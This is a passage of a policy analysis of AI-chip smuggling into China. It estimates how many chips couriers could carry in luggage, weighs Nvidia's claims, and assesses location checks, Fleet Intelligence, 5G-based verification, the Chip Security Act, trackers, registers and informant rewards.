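These transactions are worth about $15 million, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named, so it would miss a shipment labelled "computer components", and the procurement search covered about six months. Its figures are therefore a minimum. The findings are more useful as evidence of who buys restricted chips than of how many there are.

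### How many suitcases it would take

The student from Singapore carried six chips. If every courier carried six H100s, bringing in 660,000 H100-equivalents would take 110,000 trips. Nearly all of the estimated smuggling happened in 2024 and 2025, so about 150 couriers would have had to land in China every day for two years.

| Six of these per trip | H100-equivalents each | Trips for 660,000 |
|---|---|---|
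| A100 card | 0.3 | about 350,000 |
| RTX 6000 Pro | about 0.5 | about 220,000 |
| H100 | 1 | 110,000 |
| B200 module | 2.5 | 44,000 |

The H100 row slightly understates the number of trips needed, because the plug-in card is about a quarter slower than the module that defines the unit. With plug-in cards, the number rises to roughly 145,000. The B200 row is mostly theoretical, because the server that the modules need would still have to travel as cargo.

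A hundred and fifty couriers a day is physically possible. Changi airport alone handles more than a thousand times as many passengers, and at $100 a chip the couriers' pay would come to $66 million, a small sum beside billions of dollars of hardware. The type of hardware is a stronger objection to the idea that most chips went in luggage. Blackwell data-centre chips, which have no plug-in version, make up about half of Epoch AI's total by computing power. Most of the older chips in the documented cases also moved as servers or baseboards. Even a dealer with 400 single cards in stock, the average in Grunewald and Fist's listings, would have needed 67 courier trips at six cards each, and a single pallet would have been much simpler.

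Only one of the 12 cases in Epoch AI's list is known to involve luggage, and it accounts for six of about 157,000 chips, or 0.004%. In another case, a Shenzhen merchant had 60 A100s, few enough for couriers to have carried, but the route is unknown.

The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.004%, because investigators find large schemes far more easily than small ones. A company that buys thousands of chips has to deal with suppliers, banks and freight firms, which all keep records. Catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals, as Epoch AI points out, but a student who flies home once has none. Prosecutors have little reason to spend months on six chips, and journalists mostly find sellers who are looking for customers, which couriers aren't. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of one quarter is therefore much too high for hand-carried chips.

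Couriers would have needed 1,100 trips with six H100s each, or about three trips every two days, to supply even 1% of the 660,000. The student would be the only publicly known case out of 1,100, which is believable given how few checks there are on departing passengers. A 10% share would have required 11,000 trips and a supply of 66,000 plug-in accelerators, and a trade of that size would probably have led to more than one interview and at least one known prosecution. Luggage probably carried less than 1% of the smuggled computing power, though the evidence doesn't rule out a few per cent.

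These estimates are based on cases involving data-centre accelerators, so they leave out some of what couriers carry, such as a single RTX 5090 that a student takes home or a commuter's memory chips. Including these would raise the number of smuggled items more than the amount of computing power.

### Nvidia's case that smuggling matters little

Nvidia has long maintained that there is no evidence of its chips being diverted. It has also argued that smuggled hardware is of limited use, and called building data centres from it "a losing proposition" in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times report of July 2025. Nvidia provides service and support only for authorised products. It stressed in its reply to the baby-bump story that its systems are large, heavy and delicate.

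Nvidia is largely right about luggage. Its main products are now too big for a suitcase, and a large cluster also needs fast networking equipment so that thousands of chips can exchange data. Parts fail every week, and an operator without the manufacturer's help has to find spares and solve software problems alone. Frequent breakdowns leave every chip in the cluster idle. This makes a smuggled chip worth less to a big AI company than the same chip bought legally, although prices in autumn 2026 suggest that some buyers still want smuggled chips badly.

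Large systems can be smuggled, despite claims that they are too hard to move. In 2026 Malaysian officers seized 102 servers at a single airport, and prosecutors allege that thousands more got through elsewhere. A 72-chip Blackwell rack weighing about 1.4 tonnes turned up in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, traced it by serial number to a Malaysian customer who had received it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had the required permits and a signed promise that the buyer would not resell the rack to a restricted destination.

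In a 2024 case, a broker helped a company in eastern China order about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through Malaysia. Epoch AI notes that the order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Grunewald and Fist say the broker had rented data-centre space to house the chips until the inspection was over, and that the chips then went to China.

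Nvidia's later statements are more cautious. udn's *將逾50億元輝達晶片輸中 美檢方揭走私集團手法* reports that, after American prosecutors announced the Hao Global case in December 2025, a spokesperson said that even second-hand sales of older products were subject to strict review, and that the company would work with the government and customers to prevent second-hand smuggling. The spokesperson also said that millions of controlled GPUs were in use in businesses, homes and schools. GPUs spread this widely are hard to track, and couriers can get them from these same places.

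Nvidia has a reason to play down smuggling, because evidence of it makes tighter export rules more likely, and those would reduce its legal sales. But Nvidia has also called illicit trade a burden on its business, and because demand exceeded supply for most of this period, it could have sold the same chips to other buyers.

The number of smuggled chips is also small compared with the number American companies own. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, written before it made its own estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI judged that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the largest American cloud companies. Its later median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is consistent with that judgment.

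### Who gains from a few cards

CNAS estimated in 2023 that a developer needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips to train a leading AI model, and the largest companies now use many more. Six H100s make no difference to such a company. CNAS suggested that enforcement would seriously hinder China's ability to build leading models if it held smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year for the whole country. Couriers alone might have brought in more than that, but those chips would have been scattered among many buyers.

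A university laboratory can need just a few more cards to make a project possible. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Two 80-gigabyte H100 cards can just hold it, and six leave room to run experiments or serve several users. A start-up can adapt a freely available model to its own product on similar hardware. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in six months of procurement records would fit into ten suitcases at six per suitcase, although nothing indicates that they travelled that way.

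The US government worries most about some of these small buyers. Most of the institutions in that group have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, according to C4ADS. A military laboratory that analyses satellite images or tests a guidance system may need only a handful of accelerators, which a courier could deliver.

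## 2025 and 2026: new measures against smuggling, and whether they would catch a hand-carried chip

Most measures that American lawmakers, officials and Nvidia have taken up since 2025 are meant to track where a chip is after its sale. This works much better for a server that should be in a particular data centre than for a card that a traveller bought in a shop. Pressure for such measures grew in autumn 2026. On 1 December Jensen Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China despite the controls, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

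### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

In a location check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number and measures how long the answer takes to arrive. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, so no other chip can give the same answer.

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

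greatest possible distance = 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds) / 2.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, and a 10-millisecond reply rules Shenzhen out. A 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore on a slow connection. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so landmarks have to be fairly close to the data centres they check.

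In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that developing the chip's software would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100. The check works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. Someone who controls the network or a landmark could also falsify the timing. To make this harder, Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip to a specific location and putting many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

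A location check would not have stopped the student who flew six chips from Singapore, because a chip in a bag has no power or network connection. The check could have triggered an alert later, but only if someone had expected those chips to connect from a particular place.

It would have been far more useful against the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case, because even a dummy with a convincing label has no working chip to sign a reply.

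### Nvidia's own software

In August 2025 Nvidia rejected proposals for a remote off switch in its chips. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use such features too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over alleged security risks in the H20.

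That December, Nvidia introduced software that can estimate a GPU's location partly from network delays. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install it themselves to monitor their hardware, and that it cannot disable a GPU. Nvidia could therefore offer a location check without going back on its statement about kill switches. But Jacobs also points out that operators can decline to take part, which makes the software a poor defence against smuggling.

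Nvidia has since made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a November 2026 Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

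Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That number is about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled through 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia named no penalty for ignoring it.

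The requirement does not apply to a student with a gaming card or to a university laboratory. The software supports only Hopper and later generations, according to TecnoAndroid, so it would not run on the chips from Singapore if they were A100s. The requirement could expose a foreign neocloud that sent its servers on to China, because the company would have to account for the missing machines in an audit. Hao Global, the dormant Texas company that bought baseboards from Lenovo, would not have had to install the software.

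### A radio inside the chip

Internet delays vary, so a location check has to allow enough time for the slowest legitimate reply. That extra time could hide a relay, equipment at an approved site that forwards messages to a chip somewhere else. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) propose reducing the extra time by building a 5G radio into the GPU's package. The chip would answer through a private mobile-phone cell at the data centre, run by a licensed operator rather than the chip's owner.

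Each millisecond between the fastest honest reply and the slowest reply that the checker accepts could hide about 100 km. In simulation, a low-delay form of 5G reduced this gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km, and the checker rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every relayed reply only when the replies came from 2,000 km away.

A chip that passes a check receives permission to compute for a short time and stops working when the permission expires. The checker would reject about one honest reply in 1,000, so a single failure pauses the chip only until it next passes. The checker flags a chip that fails nine of its last 1,000 checks. If honest failures are independent, an honest chip would be flagged in about one in a million series of 1,000 checks.

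Rajaraman and colleagues tested the timing only in simulation, with one chip per cell and no other traffic, while a real cell might serve thousands of chips. Their design also depends on parts of 5G that the simulator did not include.

Unlike the other measures, this one would make a smuggled chip useless. A plug-in accelerator with such a radio would soon stop working away from its approved cell, whether it had travelled in a suitcase or a crate. But the method needs new hardware, so it would not affect chips already sold. Rajaraman and colleagues designed it for data centres and excluded consumer GPUs in homes, so a student could still fly home with a working RTX 5090.

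### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US Senate in May 2025. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before export. Export licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

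The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is considerably looser than Cotton's original:

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
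|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Signal timing, on-site audits, assurances from trusted companies, or other methods |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| Gaming and workstation cards | Covered if export-controlled | Excluded unless designed or marketed for data centres |
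| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive requirements that unduly burden US competitiveness |

Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any physical change to a chip for location checks, so it would not bring about the 5G system, which needs a new radio and a way to halt the chip.

The amendment excludes products not meant for data centres, which are most of what a courier can easily buy. The RTX 5090 is excluded, and the workstation version of the RTX 6000 Pro probably is too. An H100 plug-in card is covered, but a courier who ignores the licence requirement has no reason to obey a second rule. The act would help in that case only if Nvidia put the feature into every card it made, including those sold in the United States.

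Huizenga's text also exempts chips while they are in the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, told Lenovo that his first 60 baseboards were for an American customer, so the requirement would not have applied to that sale when it was made. For his next order, he named a company in Thailand. Those baseboards would have needed a security mechanism before they left the United States, and someone would later have had reason to ask why none of them was in Thailand.

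The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the vote covered the whole $1.15 trillion package, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip export bills, none of which the Trump administration had endorsed.

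On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to put all three bills into the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bills had changed very little in the negotiations. Neither chamber had voted on the final package by 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law. If it keeps the June deadline, its main requirement may not take effect until late 2027.

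Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but Huizenga's version would do much less than that.

### Trackers in shipments

A tracker hidden in a crate can follow chips while they are switched off in transit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

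A tracker could have recorded the part of the journey that Greg Lui, the Californian accused of sending servers to China through Malaysia, allegedly left out of his papers. But officers have to choose which shipment to track before it leaves, so they need some reason to suspect it. Nobody suspected the student from Singapore, and when a courier buys one card in a shop, there is no shipment to track.

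### Serial numbers and inspections

Chips already have serial numbers, which investigators have used to trace hardware after it was smuggled. Gigabyte used them to trace the Blackwell rack in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Avellar and Grunewald want the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to keep a central register of chips and their owners. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad.

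A register is more useful if officials can check it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so this would add little work. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

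Such requests would find large diversions much more easily than small ones. Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips and has secretly sold 100. Ten random requests have about a 65% chance of including a missing chip. If an employee has instead carried off six, the chance is only about 6%, and officials would need to request roughly 320 chips to raise the chance to 90%. A card that a student bought in a shop would probably not be in the register.

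Inspectors can also visit the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald consider visits effective but expensive, and would save them for risky exports. After the Super Micro case, they advise inspectors to verify the identity of the people who meet them and to make sure the machines work. Video inspections cost less but are easier to stage, so the inspector should give unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular server. Accredited private auditors could do some of this work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

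A count of the chips in a data centre misses any that never arrived there. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs deployed by Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. But Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia located at the company's sites.

International nuclear inspectors had a similar problem when they relied heavily on visits to known facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. They then began using a broader range of information about each country. For chips, that would include company records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate filings for hidden owners before a sale. A basic check of this kind should have raised doubts about Hao Global or the Florida property company that bought AI chips, but it would not help with a shop that sells one graphics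 card to a student.

### Rewards for informants and more staff at BIS

The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. It is not one of the three chip bills that Eastland lists in the defence package. Informants whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and bar employers from punishing workers for making one.

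On a penalty of $95 million, the amount Cadence had to pay, the reward would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million. That might well persuade someone at a freight company or warehouse to speak up, such as the worker who grew suspicious while relabelling GPUs for Fanyue Gong. Many such people handle a large shipment.

A courier may deal with only one or two people, and they have less to gain by informing because the reward comes out of fines the government has collected. It would rarely collect much from a student abroad. An informant could still be useful if one organiser were sending many couriers.

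More staff would help BIS follow up on tips and failed location checks. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough, so they want exporters and private auditors to do much of the checking. Unless BIS also changed what happens at airports, more agents would mostly help it catch chips shipped as freight.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | A card in a suitcase | A falsely declared server |
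|---|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | Prototype for the H100; Nvidia has its own version | Could reveal it only after arrival, if it is registered and connected | Could reveal it after installation, or by its silence |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia will require it for neoclouds outside the US | Would miss it | Could reveal it if the buyer is a neocloud |
| 5G radio in the package | Simulation only | Would disable a future data-centre card | Would disable a future server |
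| Chip Security Act | In the final defence package, awaiting votes | Would miss gaming cards | Could reveal it if the declared user is abroad |
| Shipment trackers | In use on selected shipments | Would miss it | Could reveal the route if officers already suspect it |
| Register and return requests | Proposal | Would seldom find it | Likely to reveal a large diversion |
| Inspections of buyers | In use | Would miss it | Could reveal it if inspectors test the machines |
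| Informant rewards | Passed by the Senate | Little effect | Could prompt a tip from a worker |

### Cost, security and sales

According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia has called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia is requiring customers to use tracking software, but the company has not shown that the software works when an owner wants to hide a chip.

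Cost is a weak objection to signal timing. The highest estimate for running the landmarks is $12.5 million a year, roughly the asking price of four B300 servers in Shenzhen and about 0.006% of the $216 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for its last fiscal year. Regular inspections or a radio in every chip would cost far more.

Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks could weaken the systems that run on the chips, including those of American allies. Any added software is another possible target for attackers. But a check that can only report a location is less dangerous than an off switch, and Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security.

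The privacy problem depends on who owns the chip. A cloud company rarely needs to hide which city its data centre is in, but few people would want the government to know where their home computer is. Excluding gaming cards avoids that intrusion but leaves out the cards that are easiest to carry.

Buyers might also turn to a competitor to avoid monitoring. According to The Business Times, the strongest argument against tighter controls is Huang's argument that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. That argument is mainly about bans, but a location check that foreign buyers distrusted could have a similar but milder effect.

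Supporters reply that American chips are too far ahead for most buyers to switch. FDD Action (2026), a Washington lobbying group, cites an estimate that American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Supporters also think the act could help sales, because under both versions Commerce would consider whether countries could receive chips more freely if the chips had security features.

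Chips already in China are harder to control. A software update could add a location check to some of them, but buyers of smuggled hardware have good reason not to install it. The low replacement rate at the American supercomputing centre suggests that most of these chips will keep working for years. New checks would therefore affect the latest servers first and the older accelerators that fit in a suitcase last.

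### Are hardware controls futile?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) make a broader argument against hardware controls in *Whack-a-Chip*. They found that Chinese AI companies were using restricted chips and also getting more out of weaker ones. Their main example is Tencent, which used the H20, then legal to export, for its Hunyuan-Large language model. They argue that more efficient software and model designs had eroded the advantage the United States hoped to gain by restricting powerful chips. If so, even a perfect location check would protect much less than its supporters expect.

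The example shows that a company can build a capable model despite a ban on the best chips, but it is weaker evidence that the ban has no effect. A company that uses chips more efficiently can still do more with more of them, and its American competitors can adopt many of the same techniques. Chinese technology founders have named access to computing power as the main limit on their growth, ahead of money or engineers, according to FDD Action. Buyers would be unlikely to pay several times the American price for a server if better software were a full substitute.

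Avellar and Grunewald set a lower standard for success, under which a measure can be worthwhile even if some smugglers get past it, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive. By that standard, signal timing could be valuable against an organiser who needs to keep thousands of servers hidden for years, but it would add almost nothing to the costs of a courier with one gaming card.

### Would legal sales shrink the black market?

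Another approach is to let Chinese companies buy good chips legally, so that fewer need a smuggler. Legal H200 sales should have been a test of this. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). That is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the total number of chips smuggled through 2025.

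The black market did not obviously shrink. Sellers' prices for an H200 server nearly tripled between January and October 2026. But this is weak evidence of how freely available legal chips would affect the black market, because Beijing held most of the H200s back and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. An American licence does not guarantee a legal supply, because China can approve imports selectively to support its own chipmakers (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

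Legal H200 sales would also leave demand for Blackwell chips unmet, and Congress is about to make those chips harder to license. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Some buyers could not use a legal market even if Beijing opened it fully. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on an American export blacklist. Washington is unlikely to license a sale to such a buyer. This was probably the order from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an for two plug-in cards, which a courier could carry in one bag.
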